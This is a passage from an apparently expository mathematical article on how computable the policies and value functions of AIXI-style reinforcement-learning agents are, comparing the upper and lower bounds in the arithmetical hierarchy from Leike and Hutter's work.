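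value < q exactly when there is an ℓ such that, for all k, φ(m,k) < ψ(ℓ)

Both statements are Σ_2, so the value is Δ_2-computable. With discounting, the second statement becomes

value < q exactly when there are ℓ and m₀ such that, for all m ≥ m₀ and all k, φ(m,k) < ψ(ℓ)

The new quantifiers merge with the old ones of the same kind, so the condition is still Σ_2 and the value is Π_2-computable. The value is at least q if and only if for all ℓ and m₀ there are m ≥ m₀ and k with φ(m,k) ≥ ψ(ℓ). It is greater than q if and only if this holds with some larger fraction in place of q. This second condition has three alternating quantifiers, so the value is Δ_3-computable, one level higher than with a fixed lifetime.

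The published derivations contain small errors about equality that do not affect the level in the arithmetical hierarchy. The 2015 paper and Leike's thesis use a "for all, there is" formula for "value > q", but it expresses "value ≥ q". Leike and Hutter's journal article uses "value < q" instead, but one intermediate step replaces "the limit of f(m) is below the threshold" with "f(m) is below the threshold from some m onward". These differ when the threshold is 1, the reward is 1 at every step and the weights are 1/2^t, because f(m) = 1 − 1/2^m is always below 1 but its limit is 1. The article's final formula is correct if the estimates ψ(ℓ) are strictly increasing.

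The effective horizon does not help with the iterative value. It limits how much later rewards can add, but if the environment stops, even long after the horizon, the agent loses credit for every reward it received before the stop.

### The cost of exact ties

Leike and Hutter define one particular optimal policy by listing the actions in a fixed order of preference to break ties. The policy takes action a if its value is greater than that of every earlier action in the list and at least as great as that of every later one.

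Suppose the values are Δ_n-computable. The statement that a is worth more than b is Σ_n, because it holds exactly when some fraction q lies below a's value and above b's. The statement that a is worth at least as much as b is the negation of a Σ_n statement, so it is Π_n. The policy combines statements of both kinds, so it is Δ_(n+1).

The extra level comes from detecting ties. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. Action B gives it with probability 1/2 + 1/2^(s+1) if a certain program halts at step s, and with probability 1/2 if the program never halts. We can calculate both values to any accuracy by running the program for long enough. But a policy that prefers A in ties takes B if and only if the program halts. Always taking B is also optimal here and is trivially computable, so preferring B in ties would have avoided the problem. When many pairs of actions are nearly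 tied, there may be no single order of preference that avoids it.

The theorem guarantees only that at least one optimal policy lies at level n + 1. In an environment where every action is always equally good, every policy is optimal, including policies outside the arithmetical hierarchy.

For iterative AIXI, this gives Δ_3 with a fixed lifetime and Δ_4 with discounting.

### Choosing a nearly best action

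Leike and Hutter remark that checking whether two actions have exactly the same value seems like a waste of resources if small losses do not matter. For a tolerance ε = 1/k, they use a grid of fractions 0, 1/(2k), 2/(2k), …, 1. Each action gets the lowest grid point that is less than ε/2 away from its value. The policy takes the action with the highest grid point and breaks ties by the order of preference.

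With ε = 0.1, the grid points are 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on. If two actions have values 0.62 and 0.53, they get the grid points 0.60 and 0.50, and the policy takes the first action. If the values are 0.62 and 0.61, both get 0.60, and the policy takes whichever action comes first in the order of preference, losing at most 0.01. There are only finitely many ways to assign grid points to actions, so searching through them adds no unbounded quantifier, and the policy stays at the same level of the arithmetical hierarchy as the value function.

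The construction needs two repairs, the first for values exactly ε/2 from a grid point, such as 0.65 and 0.60 in this example. Leike and Hutter treat "less than ε/2 away" as decidable at the level of the value, but at the boundary it is another exact comparison. A program with the right oracle can avoid this comparison by using any fraction it has shown to be close enough to the value.

The second problem is that the grid limits only the loss from a single choice. Suppose that at every step action A gives a reward of 0.99 and action B gives 0.6, with weights 0.9^t. Taking B once and A afterwards is worth 0.1 · 0.6 + 0.9 · 0.99 = 0.951. With ε = 0.1, the values 0.951 and 0.99 both get the grid point 0.95, so a policy that prefers B in ties takes B at every step. Its value is 0.6, 0.39 below the optimum.

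The tolerance must therefore shrink from step to step. If the action at step t is within ε/2^t of the best, the total loss from any history onward is at most ε, as in the earlier construction for infinite action sets. In the example, each use of B adds 0.039 to the loss. The tolerance is 0.05 at step 1 and 0.025 at step 2, so the agent can take B at step 1 but never again. A program can calculate these tolerances, so the level does not change.

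This repair relies on the Bellman equation, which holds for the recursive value but not for the iterative one. Under the iterative value, there may be no policy that is near the optimum after every history, because the agent's plans can change. An "ε-optimal" iterative agent is best understood as one that, after every history, takes an action whose optimal iterative value is within ε of the highest. The original grid is enough for that, and it gives Δ_2 for iterative AIXI with a fixed lifetime and Δ_3 with discounting.

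### Why the recursive value closes the gap

For the recursive value, which counts every reward received, the best expected total up to a cut-off m after taking action a at step t is

N_m(h, a) = Σ_e [ γ_t·r_t·ν(hae) + max over a′ of N_m(hae, a′) ]

where N_m is 0 for steps after m. (The explicit formula in the papers puts all the maxima and sums in front of a single bracket. Read literally, that would count an early reward once for every possible continuation.)

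Raising m by one adds only nonnegative terms, so N_m never decreases. A program can therefore raise m and improve its probability estimates at the same time, and the resulting lower bounds rise to the limit. So the quantifiers "there is an m" and "there is a k" merge into one. The numerator is lower semicomputable with either horizon, and the value, which is the numerator divided by Γ_t·ν(h), is limit computable. In the example where percepts depend on a program's halting, the recursive value is 1/2 whether or not the program halts on every input, because it still includes the agent's first reward.

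Exact recursive AIXI is therefore Δ_3 and its ε-optimal version is Δ_2, both with a fixed lifetime and with discounting. So the difference between the horizons for iterative AIXI comes from the requirement to survive forever, not from the infinite number of rewards.

The argument uses nonnegative rewards, but we can reach the same level for any bounded rewards if the remaining weight Γ_t is computable. Stopping the calculation at the effective horizon changes the recursive value by at most a known amount, and the truncated value is limit computable whatever the sign of the rewards. A program with a halting oracle can therefore calculate the full value to any accuracy. The argument from nonnegative rewards works even if the discount function is only lower semicomputable.

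The table lists the upper bounds.

| Agent | Definition of value | Horizon | Optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AINU and AIXI | Iterative | Fixed lifetime | Δ_3 | Δ_2 |
| AINU and AIXI | Iterative | Discounting | Δ_4 | Δ_3 |
| AINU and AIXI | Recursive | Either | Δ_3 | Δ_2 |
| AIMU | Either (they agree) | Either | Δ_2 | Δ_1 |

The 2015 paper lists each horizon separately. Leike's thesis and the journal article use the recursive value as the standard definition, so their main tables no longer distinguish between horizons. Both works give the lower levels for iterative agents with a fixed lifetime in a remark. All three sources agree on every entry above. The hardness results in the next section match several of these bounds.

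### A known environment

AIMU acts in an environment μ that never stops. If such an environment is lower semicomputable, it is fully computable. An ε-optimal policy is then computable too, and computing it only requires planning as far ahead as the effective horizon.

With weights 0.9^t and ε = 0.01, the agent calculates the best plan for the next 44 steps, takes the plan's first action, and plans again. The total loss is below 0.01 by the earlier bound for a moving horizon with these weights.

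The program can make the total rounding error as small as necessary. It must also determine when the remaining weight is small, so each weight and the sum of the weights must be computable. Both are computable for geometric weights and for 1/(t(t+1)).

Computable does not mean practical. With two actions and two percepts, a tree of 44 steps has 4^44, or about 3 · 10^26, branches.

Exactly optimal policies for a known environment are limit computable. With two actions, A and B, a program can output A first and switch to B only if it shows that B is worth more. It changes its output at most once, but it can never confirm that the two actions are worth exactly the same.

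The same truncation works for AIXI's recursive value, with the same error bound. But AIXI's probabilities are only limit computable, so the error in approximating the truncated tree is unknown. Discounting can make the distant future negligible, but it doesn't make the next percept's probability any easier to compute.

### Undecidable planning with hidden states

Leike and Hutter compare their results with older ones on planning in Markov decision processes. If the process is finite and the agent sees the state, a program can find an optimal plan in polynomial time. If the state is hidden, the usual question is whether some policy has an expected value above a given threshold. For finite horizons this question is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

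*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that, for infinite horizons, no algorithm can answer the threshold question in general. The result covers discounted total reward, undiscounted total reward, average reward, and the probability of avoiding a bad state.

A finite process with hidden states and known probabilities is a computable environment, so ε-optimal policies for it are computable in the discounted case. The threshold question is harder because it requires an exact comparison. A program can calculate the optimal discounted value to any accuracy, so it can eventually confirm that the value is above or below 1/2 when it is. If the value is exactly 1/2, the calculation never ends. Detecting a tie between two actions is difficult for the same reason, and an agent that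 accepts a small loss avoids the problem.

Without discounting, there is no effective horizon at which to truncate, so a program cannot approximate the optimal value in this way.

Leike and Hutter study lower semicomputable environments, whose probabilities the agent can only approximate from below. Finding an ε-optimal policy for such an environment is therefore undecidable in general, even with discounting.

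### What a limit computable agent delivers

An ordinary program can compute the ε-optimal version of AIXI in the limit, without the oracle used in the grid construction. Given a history up to step t, the program keeps improving its estimates of the actions' values. It starts with any action and switches only when another action's estimate is higher by more than ε/2^t.

The program eventually stops switching actions. Once every estimate differs from its limit by at most a quarter of the tolerance, each switch raises the true value of the chosen action by more than half the tolerance. Values cannot exceed 1, so only finitely many switches are possible, and the final action is within ε/2^t of the best. Without the tolerance, the program could switch forever between two equally good actions as their estimates fluctuated.

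For every history, the program's guesses settle on a good action, but nothing signals that they have done so. An agent that uses its guess after a million steps of computation follows a computable policy, and the theorem gives no guarantee of how good that policy is.

A fixed ε also lets the agent ignore unlikely environments. An environment with a 7-bit description starts with a prior weight of 1/128, or about 0.008, though evidence can raise this weight later. If the agent must be within 0.01 of the optimum for the mixture, it can act as if this environment did not exist, since ignoring it lowers the agent's value by at most the environment's weight.

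This is one reason to let ε shrink over time. Leike and Hutter note that it can go to zero at any computable rate without changing the level of the policy. The tolerances ε/2^t already have this effect, because the total loss from step t onward is at most ε/2^(t−1). With ε = 0.1, the agent is within 0.0001 of optimal from step 11 onward. An exactly optimal policy would need zero tolerance at every step, and the program would then not be guaranteed to stop switching.

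Leike and Hutter use such policies to build an agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal, which AIXI is not because it explores too little. A policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class, its average shortfall from the optimal value over the first t steps goes to zero as t grows. BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, explores for a whole effective horizon whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold ε_t, and otherwise acts like AIXI for one step.

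The exact version of BayesExp is Δ_3. Leike and Hutter replace its optimal policies with nearly optimal ones, including a version of AIXI that is 1/2^t-optimal at step t. The resulting agent is limit computable and weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. The comparison with ε_t also needs some tolerance, because a program cannot detect exact equality. Their theorem requires the effective horizon for ε_t, divided by t·ε_t, to go to zero. With weights 0.9^t and ε_t = 1/√t, this ratio is 0.44 at step 10,000 and about 0.07 at step 1,000,000. With weights 1/(t(t+1)), the horizon is so long that the ratio grows without limit.

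### Estimates that only rise

Wyeth and Hutter prove a stronger result about the value itself. Their agents maximise a utility function, and when an environment may stop, they evaluate it by its worst case, using the Choquet integral. If the utility is nonnegative and continuous, and both the utility and the environment are lower semicomputable, then the optimal value is also lower semicomputable (Σ_1), which is below the general limit computable level.

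The proof assigns to each finite history the lowest utility among its continuations. A program can approximate this number from below. Because there are finitely many actions and percepts, the set of continuations is compact, so after finitely many steps the program finds a lower bound that holds for all of them. Weighting these bounds by the rising probability estimates gives rising estimates of a policy's value. The program repeats this for more and more policies and keeps the highest result.

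For discounted rewards that are never negative and can be 0, this worst-case value equals the recursive value. Leike and Hutter's proof, where the numerator is lower semicomputable, already implied the result in this case. The extension to other utility functions is new. The agent normally divides by the probability of the history so far, and the value is then often no longer lower semicomputable. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that the agent can skip this division, since it does not affect which policy is best.

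Negative rewards show why the worst case matters. Suppose the first percept arrives only if a certain program halts, and it brings a reward of −1. All later rewards are 0. If the program never halts, the environment ends before the first percept. With weights 1/2^t, the recursive value is −1/2 if the program halts and 0 otherwise. Confirming that the value is above −0.1 therefore requires confirming that the program never halts. Estimates of the value start at 0 and may fall, so the value is upper semicomputable but in general not lower semicomputable.

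By contrast, estimates of the worst-case value can only rise with new information, because a pessimistic agent assumes the worst about any probability it has not yet accounted for. If the possible rewards are −1 and 0, for example, the worst continuation gives −1 forever, so the estimate starts at −1 and rises to −1/2 if the program halts. Under the death interpretation, where a stop counts as 0, this guarantee holds only if 0 is the worst possible reward.

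Wyeth and Hutter caution that lower semicomputability does not directly improve the result on ε-optimal policies, which needs only limit computability. To choose between two actions, an agent has to compare estimates that rise toward the actions' true values, with no known bound on the error of either estimate.

The stronger property is useful for AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI. AIXItl considers only policies up to a given length and computation time, and it relies on proofs that a policy does not overestimate its own value. If the value is lower semicomputable, a finite computation can confirm any given lower bound below the true value. According to Wyeth and Hutter, this can help show that AIXItl converges, depending on the strength of the proof system.

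## Lower bounds: how hard optimal policies must be

The Δ_3 upper bound for recursive AIXI leaves open whether AIXI can be computed by an easier method. Leike and Hutter prove lower bounds to rule out easier methods. They show that AIXI is incomputable for every universal computer, but their stronger results hold only for environments or universal computers that they designed for the proofs.

### An environment that simulates the agent

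Suppose a program could compute an optimal policy π for the universal mixture ξ. Then a computable environment μ could simulate π and give reward 0 as long as the agent acts as π would, then reward 1 at every step from the first different action onward. Leike and Hutter call μ the adversarial environment. Since μ is computable, the mixture contains it with some prior weight w > 0.

An agent that follows π in μ never receives reward. Let Z_t be the probability that ξ gives to the percepts of this run before step t. Z_t never increases with t, and it never falls below w because μ gives each of these percepts probability 1. It therefore converges to a limit Z ≥ w.

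If the agent keeps following π from step t, ξ gives probability Z/Z_t to the event that the rewards stay at 0 forever. The value of π is therefore at most 1 − Z/Z_t = (Z_t − Z)/Z_t. If the agent deviates, it gets reward 1 forever in μ, whose share of the mixture at step t is w/Z_t, so the optimal value is at least w/Z_t. At some step Z_t − Z drops below w, and from then on deviating is better than following π, which contradicts the assumption that π is optimal.

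For example, let w = 0.001 and Z = 0.4. At a step where Z_t = 0.4003, following π is worth at most 0.0003/0.4003, or about 0.0007, and deviating is worth at least 0.001/0.4003, or about 0.0025, so deviating is better. Leike and Hutter reach the same conclusion from a general theorem about learning. The mixture's estimate of the value of π must converge to the true value, 0, but the prior weight w keeps the optimal value from going to 0.

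The proof covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties, as well as agents that maximise the iterative value. Such an agent changes its plans only because it ignores rewards it has already received, and in μ it has received none before it deviates.

The argument also applies to approximations. Suppose a computable policy is within ε_t of the optimal value after every history up to step t, and ε_t goes to zero. In the environment that simulates this policy, its value under ξ goes to zero while the optimal value stays at or above w, so its shortfall eventually exceeds ε_t. Nearly optimal versions of AIXI whose tolerance shrinks to zero can therefore be limit computable, but not computable. For a fixed tolerance ε, the argument doesn't rule out a computable policy if w is smaller than ε.

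The argument also gives no stronger lower bound for AIXI than incomputability. If π is not computable, the environment that simulates it need not belong to the mixture, so the contradiction does not follow.

### The same argument with a fixed lifetime

For a fixed lifetime m, Leike and Hutter's 2015 proof adds only the condition that m be greater than t. This is not enough because m is an input to the program, so the policy, the environment that simulates it and that environment's weight all change with m, and t depends on all three. A finite table contains an optimal policy for any single lifetime, so no single lifetime can give a contradiction.

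Very long lifetimes with short descriptions repair the proof. Let d_i be the amount by which Z_t falls at the step when i rewards are left, including the one at that step. These amounts add up to at most 1. When j rewards are left, the value of following π is at most X_j/Z_t, where

X_j = (1/j) · (1·d_1 + 2·d_2 + … + j·d_j)

In the sum of X_j/j for j from 1 to m, each d_i contributes at most 2·d_i, so the sum is at most 2. The sum of 1/j over the same range is greater than ln m, so at least one X_j is below 2/ln m.

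Now let m = 2^(2^n). The environment's program needs to contain only n, so its weight is at least a constant times 1/n², while 2/ln m is about 2.9/2^n. For n = 30, the lower bound on the weight is about 0.001 times the constant, and 2/ln m is about 0.000000003. For large enough n, deviating is therefore better at some step, so no program can compute optimal policies for all lifetimes.

### Hiding a question in an environment

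To prove more than incomputability, Leike and Hutter build environments in which an agent can choose correctly only if it can answer a hard question. Their first example is for discounting with the iterative value, which counts rewards only in histories that never stop. Let A be any Σ_3 set, so that for some decidable relation S

n ∈ A exactly when there is an i such that for all t there is a k with S(n, i, t, k)

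The environment first shows ones, with reward 0. At each step, the run of ones ends with probability 1/2, and the agent sees a zero instead. The number of ones, n, selects the question "is n in A?". For example, the agent sees three ones and then a zero with probability 1/16. Every question has a positive probability, so an optimal policy must answer all of them.

The agent then has two actions. "Safe" gives reward 0 forever. "Gamble" gives reward 1 at every step until the environment stops, if it ever does. Whether and when it stops depends on a hidden number i, which the environment drew at the start with probability 1/2^(i+1). The environment gives the reward for each t only after finding a k with S(n, i, t, k), so it stops at the first t for which no such k exists.

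For example, let A be the set of programs that halt on all but finitely many inputs, which is one of the hardest Σ_3 sets. If the hidden number is i, the rewards arrive as program n halts on inputs i, i + 1, i + 2 and so on. If the last input on which it fails to halt is 9, the environment continues forever when i is 10 or more, which has probability 1/1024. Gambling then has an iterative value of 1/1024, and playing safe has value 0. If the program fails to halt on infinitely many inputs, the environment stops for every i, and both actions have value 0.

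An agent that plays safe in ties therefore gambles exactly when n is in A. Its policy is thus Σ_3-hard and cannot be Δ_3. The hidden number in the environment corresponds to the quantifier "there is an i", since any positive chance of lasting rewards is better than 0. Surviving forever corresponds to "for all t", and each search corresponds to "there is a k".

An agent that maximises the recursive value has a much easier question to answer in this environment, because it counts the rewards it receives before a stop. For this agent, gambling is worth more than 0 if program n halts on at least one input.

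With a fixed lifetime, the environment only has to continue until the last step that counts, so only finitely many searches must succeed. A single search can check them all, so "for all t" no longer adds a quantifier. Leike and Hutter therefore use a different environment, in which playing safe gives reward 1 forever. Gambling also gives reward 1 forever if one search, which depends on n and i, succeeds. Otherwise the environment stops.

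If the search runs program n on input i, gambling is worth 1 when the program halts on every input and 15/16 when it fails to halt only on input 3. An agent that breaks ties in favor of gambling therefore gambles exactly when the program halts on every input, and deciding whether a program does so is Π_2-hard. For the run of n ones and a zero, a lifetime of n + 2 is long enough because it includes one reward after the decision. The same environment shows that the recursive agent with discounting is Π_2-hard.

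### Hard for one policy or for all of them

Each environment has a trivial optimal policy, which is always gambling in the first and always playing safe in the second. The constructions therefore show only that an agent with a particular tie-breaking rule has to solve a hard problem.

A small change to the second environment makes every optimal policy hard, though in a weaker sense. It uses two disjoint Σ_2 sets, A and B. A contains the programs that output 0 when they run on their own code with access to a halting oracle, and B contains those that output 1. No limit computable set contains all of A and nothing from B. If there were one, some program with a halting oracle would output 1 for inputs in that set and 0 for all others. On its own code, this program would output 1 if it is in the set, which would put it in B, and 0 if it is not, which would put it in A, and either case contradicts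 the assumption that the set contains all of A and nothing from B.

Each set contains n exactly when some i passes every test for that set. The agent chooses between left and right. Left gives reward 1 forever if a search finds a test for B that the hidden number i fails, and otherwise the environment stops. Right works the same way with the tests for A. If n is in A, some i passes every test for A, so right is worth less than 1. Since n is then not in B, every i fails a test for B, and left is worth exactly 1. If n is in B, right is better, and if n is in neither set, the two actions are equally good.

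Every optimal policy therefore goes left for all n in A and right for all n in B. However it breaks ties, the set of n for which it goes left contains A and nothing from B, so the policy is not limit computable.

### Nearly optimal policies on chosen universal computers

An agent that accepts a small loss avoids these difficulties. If program n fails to halt only on input 20, playing safe beats gambling by just 1/2^21. To show that nearly optimal policies are also hard to compute, Leike and Hutter need a question whose answer makes a large difference. They also want the result to hold for AIXI, so they build the question into a universal mixture.

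Their environment ν copies the universal mixture ξ until the agent has seen n ones followed by a zero. After that, playing safe gives a reward of 1/2 forever. Gambling gives 1 forever if program n halts, and otherwise the environment stops. The new mixture is

ξ′ = 1/2 · ν + 1/8 · ξ

This is also a universal mixture, because every environment keeps at least an eighth of its old weight. A universal computer could produce it by reserving all programs that start with 0 for ν and putting 111 in front of every old program.

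The environment ν copies ξ so that the evidence never lowers its posterior weight. If ν produced the ones by tossing a coin, it would give a thousand ones followed by a zero a probability of 1/2^1001. Such a regular sequence is far more probable under ξ, so ν would have almost no weight left by the time its question came up.

Leike and Hutter keep the weights 1/2 and 1/8 after the history. If program n halts, gambling is better by at least 1/2 · (1 − 1/2) − 1/8 = 1/8. The subtracted 1/8 covers the worst case, in which ξ gives value 1 to playing safe and 0 to gambling. If the program never halts, playing safe is better by at least 1/2 · 1/2 − 1/8 = 1/8. Both margins exceed 1/9, so they set ε = 1/9.

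These weights are not normalised, however, since they add up to 5/8. If ν and ξ both give the history probability p, the mixture ξ′ gives it probability 5p/8. The value after a history divides by this probability, so the correct weights are 4/5 and 1/5. The margins become

- 4/5 · (1 − 1/2) − 1/5 = 1/5 if the program halts
- 4/5 · 1/2 − 1/5 = 1/5 if it does not.

The error is harmless because the result holds for every ε below 1/5, not only for ε = 1/9. Other weights allow a larger tolerance. For example, if ν has weight 63/64 and ξ has weight 1/64, the margin is 63/128 − 1/64, or about 0.48.

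Every ε-optimal policy for ξ′ therefore gambles exactly when program n halts, regardless of how it breaks ties, so it is Σ_1-hard both with a fixed lifetime and with discounting under the recursive value.

For discounting with the iterative value, Leike and Hutter change the condition for gambling so that the reward at each step arrives only after program n has halted on one more input. The iterative value of gambling in ν is 1 if the program halts on every input and 0 otherwise, so the margins are the same. Every ε-optimal policy is then Π_2-hard and not limit computable.

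The recursive value does not lead to this result. If the program halts on its first ten inputs but not on the next one, gambling with weights 1/2^t has a recursive value of 1 − 1/1024. An agent with a tolerance of 0.01 therefore does not need to know whether the program halts on later inputs.

### Which bounds match

The table compares the published upper and lower bounds. The lower bounds for AINU hold in at least one environment, and those for AIXI hold for at least one universal computer.

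| Agent | Optimal: upper bound | Optimal: lower bound | ε-optimal: upper bound | ε-optimal: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative AINU, discounting | Δ_4 | Σ_3-hard | Δ_3 | Π_2-hard |
| Iterative AIXI, discounting | Δ_4 | Π_2-hard | Δ_3 | Π_2-hard |
| Iterative AINU, fixed lifetime | Δ_3 | Π_2-hard | Δ_2 | Σ_1-hard |
| Iterative AIXI, fixed lifetime | Δ_3 | Σ_1-hard | Δ_2 | Σ_1-hard |
| Recursive AINU, either horizon | Δ_3 | Π_2-hard | Δ_2 | Σ_1-hard |
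| Recursive AIXI, either horizon | Δ_3 | Σ_1-hard | Δ_2 | Σ_1-hard |

The upper and lower bounds match if the lower bound rules out the next Δ level down. For example, a Σ_3-hard policy cannot be Δ_3, so Δ_4 is the best general upper bound for iterative AINU with discounting. The two bounds also correspond to the same oracle strength, because by Post's theorem a program with an oracle for a hardest Σ_3 set can decide every Δ_4 set.

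The upper and lower bounds all match for ε-optimal policies and for optimal AINU, so no one can improve Leike and Hutter's general method of deriving upper bounds without using special properties of the environment. The bounds for optimal AIXI do not match in any row. For recursive AIXI, the lower bound is Σ_1-hardness and the upper bound is Δ_3.

Leike and Hutter state in the abstract of their journal article that AIXI is not limit computable. This does not follow from their lower bound for the recursive value, which they treat as the standard one. That bound is Σ_1-hardness, and the halting problem is Σ_1-hard but still limit computable. They also expect that the exact version of BayesExp is not limit computable, but they do not prove it.

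The gap has been in the literature since 2015, and the journal version repeats it. Wyeth and Hutter still cite that article for the computability of AIXI's value function.

### Ties in a universal mixture

The Π_2-hardness of AINU depends on exact ties between the values of two actions. Every other environment in AIXI's mixture also contributes to the value of both actions. Unless these contributions are exactly equal, they break the tie, and the answer to the Π_2 question can no longer be read from the agent's choice.

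Leike and Hutter therefore leave two questions open for iterative AIXI. The first is whether some universal mixture produces infinitely many ties. They say this would raise the lower bound, but it would not be enough on its own, because the ties might be easy to recognise. The second is whether some universal mixture produces only finitely many ties, which would reduce the upper bound. A program could then store the tied histories in a finite table, and after every other history one action would be strictly best, so the policy would be at the same level as the value function.

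Leike and Hutter's trick of pairing programs, which they used for the measure mixture M̄, also works with actions. It settles the first question and closes the gap for a specially designed universal computer. The construction pairs every environment with another of the same weight that differs only in swapping the effects of the two actions at the step right after the first zero that follows a run of ones. Together, the pairs give both actions exactly the same value at that step, however many ones precede the zero.

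We can now add the environment that makes AINU Π_2-hard. For example, programs that start with 0 could run this environment, those that start with 10 the old environments, and those that start with 11 their twins, giving weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. In the added environment, nothing the agent does after its decision affects the reward, so from then on it can do whatever is best for the pairs. Any difference in value between the two actions comes only from the added environment.

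If recursive AIXI with this mixture breaks ties in favor of gambling, it gambles exactly when program n halts on every input. It is therefore Π_2-hard, which matches the Δ_3 upper bound. If we add the left-or-right environment instead, no optimal policy for the mixture is limit computable, however it breaks ties. Adding the Σ_3 environment makes iterative AIXI with discounting Σ_3-hard, which matches the Δ_4 upper bound.

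Neither of Leike and Hutter's papers contains this argument, and it covers only universal computers designed for this purpose. On other universal computers, an environment and its twin will generally have different weights. The environment with the hard question may also need a long program. If its shortest program has 100 bits, it starts with a weight of 1/2^100, and the rest of the mixture may determine the agent's choice.

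For an arbitrary universal computer, the proven lower bound on AIXI is still only that it is incomputable.
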